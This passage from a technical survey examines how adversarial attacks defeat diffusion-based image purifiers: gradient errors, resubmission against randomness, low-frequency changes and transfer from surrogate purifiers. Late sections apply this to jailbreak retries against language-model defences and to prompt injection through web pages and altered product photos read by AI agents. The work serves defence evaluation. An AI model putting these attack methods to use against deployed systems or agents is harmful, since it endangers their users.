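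Passing these checks does not prove that a test is sound. Nie and colleagues' attack was more effective against DiffPure and the classifier together than against the classifier alone, as expected from a working white-box attack. Their gradients were useful enough to pass this check, but later tests showed that they were still much worse than they could have been.

### Better gradients for diffusion purifiers

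Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. It takes 20 steps instead of DiffPure's 100, few enough for ordinary backpropagation to fit in memory. The attacker computes gradients through this shorter process, then tests the finished image on the full purifier.

Their tests used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the diffusion purifiers, they attacked 512 random test images with 200 PGD steps, averaging the gradient over 20 purifications at each step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients. Since only the gradient calculation had changed, the adjoint method had overstated DiffPure's robustness by 27.54 points.

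The table shows their results for four purifiers. ADP is the 2021 purifier of Yoon, Hwang and Lee. GDMP, which is related to DiffPure, purifies an image four times and pulls each denoising step towards the received image to preserve its content. DISCO predicts a clean colour for each pixel, using a network that is not a diffusion model.

| Defence | BPDA | Adjoint gradients | Backpropagated gradients |
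|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | not reported | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | not reported | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | not reported | 0.00% |

ADP has at most eight steps and DISCO has no long chain, so Lee and Kim could backpropagate through both directly. The original evaluations of both defenses had nevertheless relied on BPDA. DISCO's fall to zero is the clearest case because DISCO is deterministic and differentiable, so nothing prevented computing its gradient. The comparisons with BPDA are a little less controlled than the DiffPure one, because the BPDA attack ran for 100 steps instead of 200, but the difference in steps is unlikely to account for gaps of 33 to 52 points.

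A bad test can also lead designers to choose the wrong defence. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without its pull towards the received image, with a pull based on squared error, and with one based on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Under BPDA, robust accuracy was nearly the same for all three, at 75.23%, 75.59% and 74.02% respectively. Clean accuracy rose from 87.70% without the pull to 93.75% with SSIM, so anyone relying on BPDA would have picked the SSIM version. When the attack used backpropagated gradients, robust accuracy was 38.44% without the pull, 24.06% with squared error and 6.88% with SSIM. The pull evidently restores part of the attack, which the BPDA results did not show.

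Combining purification with adversarial training also looked worse under the new test, although Nie and colleagues had found that the combination improved robustness. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier with five denoising steps in front of an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. It fell to 52.97% when they doubled the number of noising steps.

They tested the adjoint method more directly on a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten steps, few enough for exact backpropagation to fit in memory. Its accuracy under attack was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact gradients. Nie and colleagues' adjoint attack on a deterministic version had been much more effective, so how badly the method fails seems to depend on the settings.

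In the original tests, the random version of DiffPure was more robust than the deterministic one by about 31 points. With Lee and Kim's better gradients, the lead fell to about 11. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness therefore seems to have come from making a good attack harder to find.

The surrogate is an approximation that gets worse with fewer steps. With 10 steps instead of 20, the measured accuracy of DiffPure rose from 46.84% to 50.12%, and with 4 steps it rose to 62.93%. The purifier was the same each time, so accuracy rose only because the attack was weaker. Lee and Kim therefore recommend exact backpropagation where memory allows and the surrogate otherwise. They also recommend PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy even with the better gradients, almost 17 points more than PGD did.

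### Exact gradients

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used checkpointing to attack DiffPure through all 100 denoising steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83%, again on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. They compare this with Lee and Kim's surrogate result of 51.13% for WideResNet-70-16, a larger classifier than the one behind the 46.84%. On that comparison, exact gradients lowered robust accuracy by about five more points.

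Li and colleagues also checked whether a longer attack would do better. Accuracy under attack was 45.64% when they doubled the purifications per gradient from 20 to 40, and 46.16% when they doubled the PGD steps from 200 to 400. Both differences from the original result are well within the random variation between runs, so this particular attack had probably reached its limit. An earlier checkpointed attack by another group had lowered accuracy only to 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few steps or too few purifications.

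Such tests take a lot of computation. With 200 PGD steps, 20 purifications per step and 100 denoising steps per purification, the attack runs the diffusion network 400,000 times for each image. Lee and Kim estimated that even a purifier with 30 network calls would take almost ten days to test on one A100 chip. This helps explain why earlier researchers settled for approximations and why most of these studies use a few hundred images.

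Li and colleagues ran DiffPure with a deterministic sampler to test whether a long denoising chain makes images harder to attack. DiffPure scored 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. The other 99 steps had made the gradient harder to compute without adding measurable robustness.

The corrected figures, from much stronger tests, still supported DiffPure's claim to handle kinds of attack that adversarial training had not covered. Li and colleagues compared a faster, five-step DiffPure with classifiers adversarially trained against per-pixel changes. Under per-pixel attacks, DiffPure kept 42.2% accuracy and the best classifier 70.72%. When the attack budget limited the sum of all pixel changes instead, DiffPure kept 44.3% and the best classifier 12.06%. When it limited the perturbation's overall length, the figures were 60.8% and 32.29%.

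Purification also did very well against attackers without access to gradients. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, DiffPure's accuracy was 93.93% on clean images and between 91.49% and 92.97% under four attacks, three that only queried the system and one that reused images made for an undefended classifier. The strongest of these attacks cut the best adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 67.23%. These results may be more relevant than white-box results for a deployed system whose weights are secret. But Lee and Kim's white-box attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 34.30% on the same dataset, at a slightly lower noise setting, so the protection depends heavily on keeping the purifier secret.

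### Faults in the attack code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the backward pass repeats the forward pass precisely. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues examined earlier implementations and found several ways they could get the gradient wrong.

One fault is that the backward pass can give the diffusion network slightly different time inputs from the forward pass. A widely used software library converts the starting time into a different number format from the one that checkpointing code may use, and the tiny rounding differences build up over the steps. On a test image with DiffPure's usual setting of t* = 0.1, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient.

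Guided purifiers such as GDMP have a further problem, because the received image affects the output through both the noisy starting point and the pull at every denoising step. Basic checkpointing accounts for only the first route. The pull is itself a gradient, so the second route requires differentiating a gradient, and standard software discards the information needed for that unless the programmer specifies otherwise. At GDMP's normal noise setting, omitting the second route produced an error more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient on the test image. Lee and Kim's attack on GDMP had also omitted it.

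If the pull also depends on random noise, the backward pass has to reuse the exact noise from the forward pass. This doesn't affect plain DiffPure, because it only adds the noise, and added noise drops out of the derivative.

Kassis and colleagues found a different mistake in the code of DiffHammer, an attack from 2024. The attack ran the purifier forwards in small steps, as the real defence does, but computed the gradient as if the steps had been larger. The resulting gradient is correct for neither the small-step purifier nor a large-step one. Lee and Kim's surrogate uses large steps in both directions, so its gradient is correct for a purifier slightly different from the real one.

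Many attacks also averaged gradients over too few purifications; earlier work typically used 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues repeated the gradient estimate 20 times for each sample size and found that the estimates kept getting closer together until about 64 purifications.

These demonstrations each used a single image, so the sizes of the errors are only illustrative. To test the practical effect, Kassis and colleagues reran the attack with corrected code, which checks that every recomputed image exactly matches the stored one. Using AutoAttack with only 10 steps, 128 purifications per gradient and one purification of the final image, they measured 48.05% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11% in 2025, also with gradients meant to be exact. For GDMP, the corrected attack gave 19.53%, compared with 24.53% for the surrogate method.

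The comparison by Kassis and colleagues lists 46.88% for DiffPure under *DiffAttack* and 48.28% under the surrogate method, so 48.05% is not a new low. With 256 test images, the standard error is about three points, which makes the three results indistinguishable. The drop from 62.11% to 48.05% shows that code described as computing exact gradients can still overstate robustness by about 14 points.

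Several groups, using different code, have measured DiffPure's robustness at roughly 46% to 51% under the same per-pixel budget when they purify the final image once. Their agreement suggests that gradient errors no longer explain much of the remaining robustness. Still, 46% is not a safe estimate of DiffPure's true robustness, because an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has more chances to succeed, and smooth, low-frequency changes outside the per-pixel budget do far more damage.

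### MimicDiffusion

Song and Lai (2023) reasonably objected that DiffPure starts from a noisy copy of the attacked image, so some of the attack stays in the process. Their method, *MimicDiffusion*, starts from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide the diffusion model towards the same content.

The guidance can still carry the attack. Let the received image be x_a = x + e, where x is the clean image and e the perturbation, and let x̂ be the model's current estimate of the clean image. Guidance that reduces the squared distance to x_a uses the gradient 2(x̂ − x − e), which contains e. Song and Lai used the sum of absolute differences instead, known as the Manhattan distance. For each colour value, its gradient is only a sign:

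sign(x̂ − x_a) = sign(x̂ − x) wherever |x̂ − x| > |e|

If the estimate is 0.3 above the clean value, a perturbation of 0.03 leaves the guidance the same as it would be for a clean image.

Their lemma guarantees identical guidance only if every colour value in the image meets this condition. Even pure noise fails it, because with colour values from −1 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, 3% to 5% of random values land close enough to the clean value for the perturbation to flip the sign. That is roughly 90 to 150 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The share grows as the estimate approaches the real picture. Song and Lai acknowledge that the lemma does not cover this close range. To limit the damage, they apply guidance only in the middle of the denoising process and add a second guidance term that compares enlarged versions of the two images.

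Song and Lai reported an average robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10, 18.49 points above the best competing method. This figure should have raised suspicion, since DiffPure gets only 89.02% on unattacked images. They also reported 61.35% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, and 61.53% on ImageNet.

Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack behind these results had no meaningful gradient. GDMP uses the received image as both the starting point and the guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance still gets some gradient through the starting point. MimicDiffusion uses the received image only as guidance, so an attack that doesn't differentiate through the guidance gets almost no information about how changes to the image affect the output.

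Another difficulty is that the published formula uses a sign function, which stays constant until its argument crosses zero. Its exact derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, as in the rounding example. If the code followed the formula literally, restoring the missing derivatives would not help an attacker. The gradient that Kassis and colleagues used presumably came from some smoother part of the implementation.

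They attacked MimicDiffusion on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, using 128 purifications to compute each gradient and another 128 to judge the result. Worst-of-N accuracy counts an image as lost if any of the second 128 purifications leads to a wrong label. MimicDiffusion's accuracy was 2.73% (7 of 256 images) by that measure and 25.78% (66 images) by majority vote over the same number of purifications. With the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier, its reported accuracy of 92.26% fell to 4.3% by worst-of-N and 27.73% by majority vote.

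The fall from 92.67% to 2.73% reflects a change in the measure as well as better gradients. A defence that mislabelled each image on 5% of random runs would score about 95% with a single purification and almost zero on the worst of 128. Majority vote is the fairer comparison, and if anything it favours the defence, since voting cancels out occasional unlucky runs. Under majority vote, MimicDiffusion still lost about 67 points and did worse than DiffPure and GDMP, the two older purifiers it was meant to improve on.

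## Randomness and repeated attempts

A diffusion purifier draws new noise every time it runs, so it may clean an attacked image on one run and fail on the next. This randomness can make the system harder to attack, because the attacker must choose an image before the purifier draws its noise. It can also make a single test an unreliable measure of robustness, because one correct label shows only that one draw worked.

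### One try, ten tries and a vote

Suppose an attacked image gets the wrong label in 5% of runs. A test with a single purification will usually count it as a success for the defence. But an attacker who submits the same image ten times will get at least one wrong label with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If an image gets the right label with probability p on each run, it gets the right label on all N independent runs with probability p^N. An attacker can therefore resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabels it, using only the returned labels and no gradients. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. A deterministic purifier gives the same result every time, so resubmitting an image gains nothing.

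Accuracy from one run per image is a fair estimate of the average, but it doesn't show how the failures are spread across images. An accuracy of 50% could mean that half the images always get the right label and half never do, or that every image gets it half the time. If an image counts as correct only when it gets the right label in all ten of ten runs, accuracy would still be 50% in the first case but about 0.1% in the second.

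Worst-of-N accuracy, which requires the right label on all N runs, applies to a system that purifies once per query and lets the attacker retry, while majority-vote accuracy applies to one that purifies N times before it answers.

Voting helps only if the right label is the most likely one. With two classes and 11 runs, an image that is misclassified on 20% of runs gets the wrong label from the vote only 1.2% of the time. An image that is misclassified on 60% of runs gets the wrong label 75% of the time, rising to 98% with 101 runs. Extra votes make the system more consistent, even when it is wrong. Voting also doesn't prevent attackers from succeeding by resubmitting an image if each vote uses new noise. An attacker who can retry 100 times against a 1.2% failure rate has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

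### Resubmission against diffusion purifiers

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured this risk for diffusion purifiers by running each of 512 CIFAR-10 images through the purifier ten times. With no attack, DiffPure's average accuracy was 90.98%, but its worst-of-ten accuracy was 76.56%, so nearly a quarter of the images got a wrong label at least once. Under the paper's attack, with the usual budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 42.54% and worst-of-ten accuracy was 22.66%.

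The failures were very unevenly spread across images. If every image had the same 42.54% chance of surviving each run, only about 0.02% would have survived all ten. Still, 46.3% of the images under DiffPure failed on some runs and not on others, and identifying them takes more than one run per image.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving M attempts requires at least M purifications. With fewer, the standard estimate, which raises the observed success rate to the power M, tends to be too high. With one run, for example, the observed rate is either 0 or 1, and raising it to the power M doesn't change it. The estimate therefore averages p, the chance of surviving one attempt, instead of the true value, p^M.

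DiffHammer addresses a problem with averaging gradients over random runs. Some noise draws may be vulnerable to one perturbation and others to a different one. The average gradient can then point between the two and produce a perturbation that works on neither group. DiffHammer estimates which draws share a vulnerability and gives their gradients more weight. It cut DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for PGD with plain averaging.

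Some of that advantage came from faulty gradients in the comparison. When Kassis and colleagues reran both approaches with corrected code, DiffHammer and standard AutoAttack left DiffPure with almost the same majority-vote accuracy, 38.28% and 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. Worst-of-ten accuracy was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under AutoAttack. That gap is more than twice its standard error, although Kassis and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind to chance. Against GDMP, DiffHammer had no advantage on either measure, so it is unclear how much selective weighting helps.

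The table shows their AutoAttack results on 256 images per dataset, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They used ten purifications per image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | Purifier | Clean, one run | Attacked, worst-of-N | Clean, vote | Attacked, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.02% | 39.45% |
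| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 91.80% | 7.03% | 92.19% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 73.63% | 21.09% | 77.34% | 32.81% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 69.14% | 20.70% | 75.00% | 32.83% |

The worst-of-N column is a harsher test than retrying a finished image N times. The attack checked N purifications at every one of its 100 steps and stopped as soon as one failed, so it had many more than N chances to succeed. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with the same classifier, Kassis and colleagues purified only the finished image, 20 times. DiffPure kept 35.16% and GDMP 8.59%. That attack ran for only 20 steps, which may explain part of the difference, but the test is closer to what an attacker would face when resubmitting one image.

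Voting improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images in every row, and more votes improved it further. With 128 purifications, majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 47.72% for DiffPure and 32.81% for GDMP, although the attacker also averaged gradients over 128 runs instead of ten. On an A100 chip, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 for ten and 26.53 for 128. On ImageNet, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25, so a small vote adds little time for small images but much more for large ones.

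### What remains when the attacker knows the noise

Testers can find out how much of a purifier's robustness comes from randomness by removing the randomness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing one random draw and checking that the attack succeeds against it. If the attack fails even then, it is probably broken. Once it works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and measure how much the success rate falls.

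In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise values the purifier would use. They compared two versions of DiffPure, one that adds noise in both the forward and reverse processes and one whose reverse process is deterministic. When the attacker knew only the forward noise, the version with the deterministic reverse process lost almost all its robustness. The other version lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the noise in both processes. If the forward noise protected the classifier by washing out the perturbation, both versions should have been about equally robust when the attacker knew only that noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly hide the best direction of attack and may be poor at removing perturbations.

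Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, split measured robustness into two parts:

robustness = robustness with the noise fixed + residual due to randomness

For the first part, they used the same noise in the attack and the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD fell from 71.9% with new noise to 23.7% with fixed noise, so by this measure about a third of the score didn't depend on randomness. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. That test used BPDA, which is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, so 29.5% may be too high.

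Liu and Wei attribute the part that remains to compression. Purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from their clean originals, raising the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. But when the noise was fixed, a set of slightly different versions of one image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier moved them all to roughly the same new place, leaving the attacker less room to reach a wrong label. When the noise varied, the radius grew to 3.28.

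They measure this effect with a compression rate, where f is the purifier with its noise fixed and η is a small random perturbation:

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Increasing the number of diffusion steps from 50 to 150 lowered this ratio from 0.299 to 0.201 and raised fixed-noise accuracy from 8.6% to 35.3%. At 100 steps, the accuracy predicted from the compression rate and the classifier's own sensitivity to perturbations was 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the compression acts mostly on directions in which natural images hardly vary.

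The residual is harder to interpret. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking. Perturbations built for two different noise draws had a correlation of 0.08, and averaging gradients raised the correlation with the best attack on the actual draw only to 0.17. But an attacker who can't predict the noise has to find one perturbation that works for many draws. The residual is real protection against a single attempt if no such perturbation exists, and a testing error if one exists but the attack missed it. Better gradients have already lowered DiffPure's score with new noise, so at least some of the residual was error.

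Lucas and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about denoising. In their test, DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise and 88% with new noise, so they credited most of its robustness to the deterministic part. However, their attack used DiffPure's published code, which relied on the inaccurate adjoint gradients. Accuracy also returned to 88% when the purifier alternated between only three noise patterns. A competent attacker could have averaged over all three, so the attack was probably too weak to show where the robustness came from.

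Noise can also seem protective when it only adds errors. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, analyse two classes that follow N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), with a classifier that goes by the sign of the input. They count robustness only among inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If the attacker can shift each input by 0.5 and the defence adds noise with variance 1, their formulas give the following results:

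| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, one run | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, vote over many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Fewer attacked inputs get the right label with the noise, although the last column makes it look slightly beneficial. Voting over many noisy outputs cancels the noise and restores the undefended classifier exactly. A diffusion purifier also denoises, so voting over its outputs does not necessarily cancel the whole defence.

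### Retries, sampling and repair at every token

These results apply to activation repair only by inference. One difference is that a language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so even if the repair is deterministic, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Making the sampling deterministic too would stop users from gaining anything by repeating the exact prompt, but they could still add a space or change a word. Each small edit would slightly change the hidden states and act much like a new random draw.

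A repair that runs at every token has many chances to fail within one answer. If it fails independently on 0.1% of tokens, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one failure. If one bad token is enough to commit the model to answering a harmful request, the risk grows with the length of the answer. If a harmful answer instead requires ten failures in a row, and each has a probability of 50%, the chance that a particular run of ten tokens all fail is only 0.1%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because attention carries information from a badly repaired state to later tokens. Testers therefore need to judge whole answers, since a per-token failure rate could make a repair look much better or much worse than it is.

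Voting is also less straightforward for text than for image labels, because ten long answers may all differ, leaving no most common one to choose. A system could vote on whether to refuse and then write one answer, but the repair could still fail during the writing. It could instead average several repaired hidden states, but the average of ordinary states may not be an ordinary state.

Voting across runs is easier when the model gives short answers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, placed diffusion purifiers in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. On questions about text in photographs, one purifier lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four runs, but by only 4.0 points when they took the most common answer from 20. They therefore treat the rule for combining runs as part of the defence. At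 1.41 seconds per run, 20 runs in sequence take about 28 seconds per photograph, a long delay for an agent that reads many pages.

An agent can also face repeated attempts even when no user retries. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page gets a new attempt each time an agent loads the page, and may need only one success among thousands of visits.

The right measure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what one success is worth. If testers publish each input's failure rate over many runs, readers can estimate several of the measures below.

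| Deployment | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets one try and cannot predict the noise | Average accuracy over many runs per input |
| The system locks the attacker out after M tries, as some login systems do | Worst-of-M accuracy, from at least M runs |
| The attacker can retry freely, as with a spam filter | Share of inputs that never fail in a long series of runs |
| The system votes before it answers | Majority-vote accuracy, with whole votes repeated if the attacker can retry |
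| The noise is fixed or predictable | Accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise |
| A chatbot could reveal dangerous information | Share of requests with at least one harmful answer, over as many attempts as a determined user could make |
| Many agents read pages that an attacker can edit | Chance of at least one success over the expected number of visits |

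## Can an attacker steer the purifier?

Kassis and colleagues reject the assumption behind purification, that a generative model pulls an image back to the natural distribution whatever the attacker has done to it. They support this with a theorem and a series of experiments. The experiments are stronger evidence because the theorem, though correct about gradients, would hold for any smooth purifier, including a perfect one.

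### What an ideal purifier would do

The assumption comes from a property of diffusion models. If the network estimated every score exactly, and the received image were a random draw from the distribution of natural images, the purified image would also be a draw from that distribution. An attacker chooses the image deliberately, so this guarantee does not apply to attacked images.

Kassis and colleagues quote a formula for where an exact reverse process would end up. Let x be the noisy image from which the process starts, scaled back up to undo the shrinking in the noise step. The probability of ending at an image u is proportional to

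p(u) · exp(−α‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

Here p(u) is the natural density, and α is again the noise setting, which equals 1 when there is no noise. The density makes unnatural outputs very rare. The exponential gives more weight to images close to x, and the attacker can move x.

Suppose that only two natural images lie near x, a cat and a dog, and that they are equally common. At α = 0.9, if the cat is closer by 0.5 in squared distance, the process ends at the cat about 90% of the time. If the attacker moves x until the dog is closer by the same margin, the process ends at the dog equally often. The dog is a natural image, so the purifier has returned x to the natural distribution, but the label is still wrong. The formula doesn't show how many images a small attack budget would endanger, because that depends on how many already lie near a boundary between classes.

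Kassis and colleagues base their argument on the flaws of real, imperfectly trained purifiers, but the cat and dog example shows that an attacker can steer even a purifier that has none of those flaws.

### The theorem and its proof

Kassis and colleagues write the network's parameters at time t as θᵗ(x) to show that the input influences what the network does. According to their theorem, an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system optimises these parameters along the entire reverse process, until the classifier tends to mislabel the purified images.

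For the proof, let Q(x) be the probability that the system mislabels x, averaged over the purifier's randomness. Let a path τ be the sequence of images from the noisy start to the output x̂.

1. Write Q as an average over paths:

   Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂) · p(τ | x) dτ

2. Differentiate with respect to x. The classifier's verdict on a given output does not depend on x, so only the probability of each path changes:

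   ∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂) · ∇ₓ p(τ | x) dτ

3. Describe the same average through the random noise z that generates the paths. The noise does not depend on x either, so the gradient can move inside the average. With M_y for the probability that the classifier gives the true label,

   ∇Q(x) = −E[∇ₓ M_y(x̂(x, z))]

4. An attack that averages gradients over many purifications estimates exactly this quantity. It therefore follows the gradient in step 2, which changes how likely the purifier is to take each path.

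The network's weights are the same for every input throughout this proof, and the notation θᵗ(x) means only that the network's output depends on its input, as any function's does. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that the attack shapes the parameters only implicitly, through changes to x.

The same four steps work if a smooth blur of random strength replaces the diffusion model. They also work for a perfect purifier, whose output does not depend on the attacker's changes, where both sides of the equation are zero. The theorem describes how an attack takes effect, but it sets no minimum on the size of that effect and does not show that an adversarial example exists within any budget.

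Kassis and colleagues also conclude that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier, but this depends on which form of the gradient one considers. In step 2, the classifier appears only as a fixed weight on each path. In step 3, the chain rule gives the product of the purifier's sensitivity to x and the classifier's sensitivity to the purified image, so the attack exploits both.

The theorem shows that attackers can steer a purifier, rather than only try to get past it as if it were a fixed filter. It also suggests that correct gradients are enough for an attack, and that special tricks against purifiers should add little. DiffAttack tests this by adding an extra loss at every denoising step to push the process off course. On ImageNet, with DiffPure and the DeiT-S classifier, it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving majority-vote accuracy at 42.21% rather than 32.81%.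 Against GDMP on CIFAR-10, it was slightly stronger, by 2.35 points. These results fit the prediction, though a poorly tuned extra loss would produce the same pattern.

The proof isn't specific to images, and Kassis and colleagues expect purifiers for speech and video to have the same weakness. However, the proof requires an input that can vary continuously, and the words of a prompt are discrete.

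### How far steering goes within the usual budget

In experiments, attackers who changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 could steer the purifier on many images but not all. Kassis and colleagues' attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 39.45% when the label was decided by majority vote over ten purifications.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) reached a similar result with separate code in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They computed exact gradients through every purification step, then classified each finished attack image by combining the results of 50 purifications. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 42.75% for a purifier of DiffPure's type and 35.29% for one built on a different diffusion model. An energy-based purifier, a kind Hill helped propose in 2020, fell from 85.69% accuracy on clean images to 6.08% under attack.

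The 50 purifications also showed that DiffAttack's code produces a weak attack. When Du and colleagues tested it with the same procedure, the two diffusion purifiers appeared to keep 61.57% and 67.65%. Combining more purifications makes the measurement steadier, but it cannot make up for a badly optimised perturbation.

Diffusion purifiers therefore do remove, or at least blunt, a good share of per-pixel attacks. An undefended classifier keeps almost nothing at this budget.

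### Smooth changes outside the usual budget

An attack that adjusts each pixel separately tends to produce fine speckle. The purifier's noise hides speckle well, and natural photographs contain little of it. Kassis and colleagues therefore adapted a watermark-removal method that spreads smooth, low-frequency changes over many neighbouring pixels.

The attack limits how different the altered image looks from the original, not how much each pixel changes. It measures this difference with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images through the features of a trained network and is meant to track what people notice. Kassis and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, which earlier studies had treated as imperceptible, and discarded any image that exceeded it.

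This attack defeated both purifiers almost completely. Across five classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, majority-vote accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.13% with DiffPure and between 0% and 0.39% with GDMP. The vote combined 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Each test used 256 images, so the best score, 3.13%, means eight images were classified correctly. Using an adversarially trained classifier after DiffPure did not help, as accuracy was 0.78%.

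The earlier one-dimensional example suggests that this happens because a purifier removes little of a shift in a direction where natural images vary widely. Gradual changes in shading and colour are among the most common differences between natural photographs, so a purifier would probably leave them mostly intact.

The low-frequency scores are not comparable with the scores at 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by much more. The perceptual limit also depends on a network's estimate of visibility, and Kassis and colleagues did not repeat the test with other perceptual measures. The attack is still relevant to security, because the 8/255 limit is a convention among testers that real attackers have no reason to follow. A jailbreak in fluent prose is more like the low-frequency attack than the per-pixel one, since it too can change the input a great deal while staying close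 to ordinary data.

### Attacks built on a different purifier

Kassis and colleagues suggest that a purifier might resist steering if it followed private random dynamics, because the attacker would not have access to the purifier's gradients. That would help only if an attacker needed access to the particular purifier in use.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether an attacker can steer a purifier in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They built adversarial images on one purifier, the surrogate, and submitted them unchanged to eight others. The attacker had no gradients from those eight and could not query them. The surrogate was a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, so its gradients took little compute. The targets were a mean filter, a filter with added noise, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure and MimicDiffusion.

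With a budget of 4/255, the images fooled the targets 80.4% of the time on average, with a range from 58.0% to 96.2%. That average includes the classifier with no purifier. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers.

With DiffPure in place, images built through the surrogate fooled the system in 63.6% of cases, compared with 6.0% for images built against the classifier alone. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on ImageNet with full knowledge of it and the same budget, and produced majority-vote error rates of 67% to 70%. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and images differed, but it suggests that hiding the purifier's details helps the defender little.

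The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Images built through the mean filter fooled DiffPure's system only 7.4% of the time, and images built through the noisy filter 7.8%. Wang and colleagues argue that a strong purifier leaves the attacker fewer options, and that perturbations that survive it tend to survive other purifiers too. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target's own purifier if a good public one is available.

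Two features of the study make the transfer look easier than it might be in practice. Every system used the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew, so only the purifier was secret. The eight purifiers averaged 92.7% accuracy on clean images, so some of the errors may have occurred without any attack. Neither feature explains the jump from 6.0% to 63.6%, because both applied equally to the weaker attack.

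Wang and colleagues also tested a version of DiffBreak's attack with a perceptual limit of 0.0258, about half the original limit. Its images fooled the targets 58.1% of the time on average. The limit matched the perceptual distance of their own attack's images, so their simpler per-pixel attack transferred better at equal visibility.

A purifier protects much better against attackers who do not expect it. Lin and colleagues attacked an AI shopping agent by altering one product photo on a web page, changing each pixel value by up to 64/255. They optimised the changes to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, but did not optimise them against diffusion purification. On 60 pages, the agent still made the right choice 85.0% of the time with one diffusion purifier. With JPEG compression, reduced colour depth or added noise instead, it did so at most 40.0% of the time, when these defences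 were set to reduce accuracy without an attack by no more than the purifier did.

An attacker can prepare for a defence without knowing its exact setting. On questions about photographs, accuracy was 70.6% with JPEG compression at quality 20 against attacks hardened for qualities between 60 and 95. Adding an attack hardened for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 58.5%. Preparing for a whole family of purifiers could work in much the same way, and the transfer results suggest that one good surrogate may be enough.

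### Do purifiers restore the original image?

Wang and colleagues also tested what purifiers do to small changes in an image. They added random noise to five copies of an image, raising or lowering every value by 16/255. They purified each copy ten times, averaged the results and compared them with the average of ten purifications of the unaltered image. If purification removed the noise, the averages should match.

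At many places in the image, the purified output had shifted away from the original value in the same direction, whichever way the noise had moved the input. Fewer places returned to the original value. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it into a consistent change. This agrees with Liu and Wei's finding that purified images were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were.

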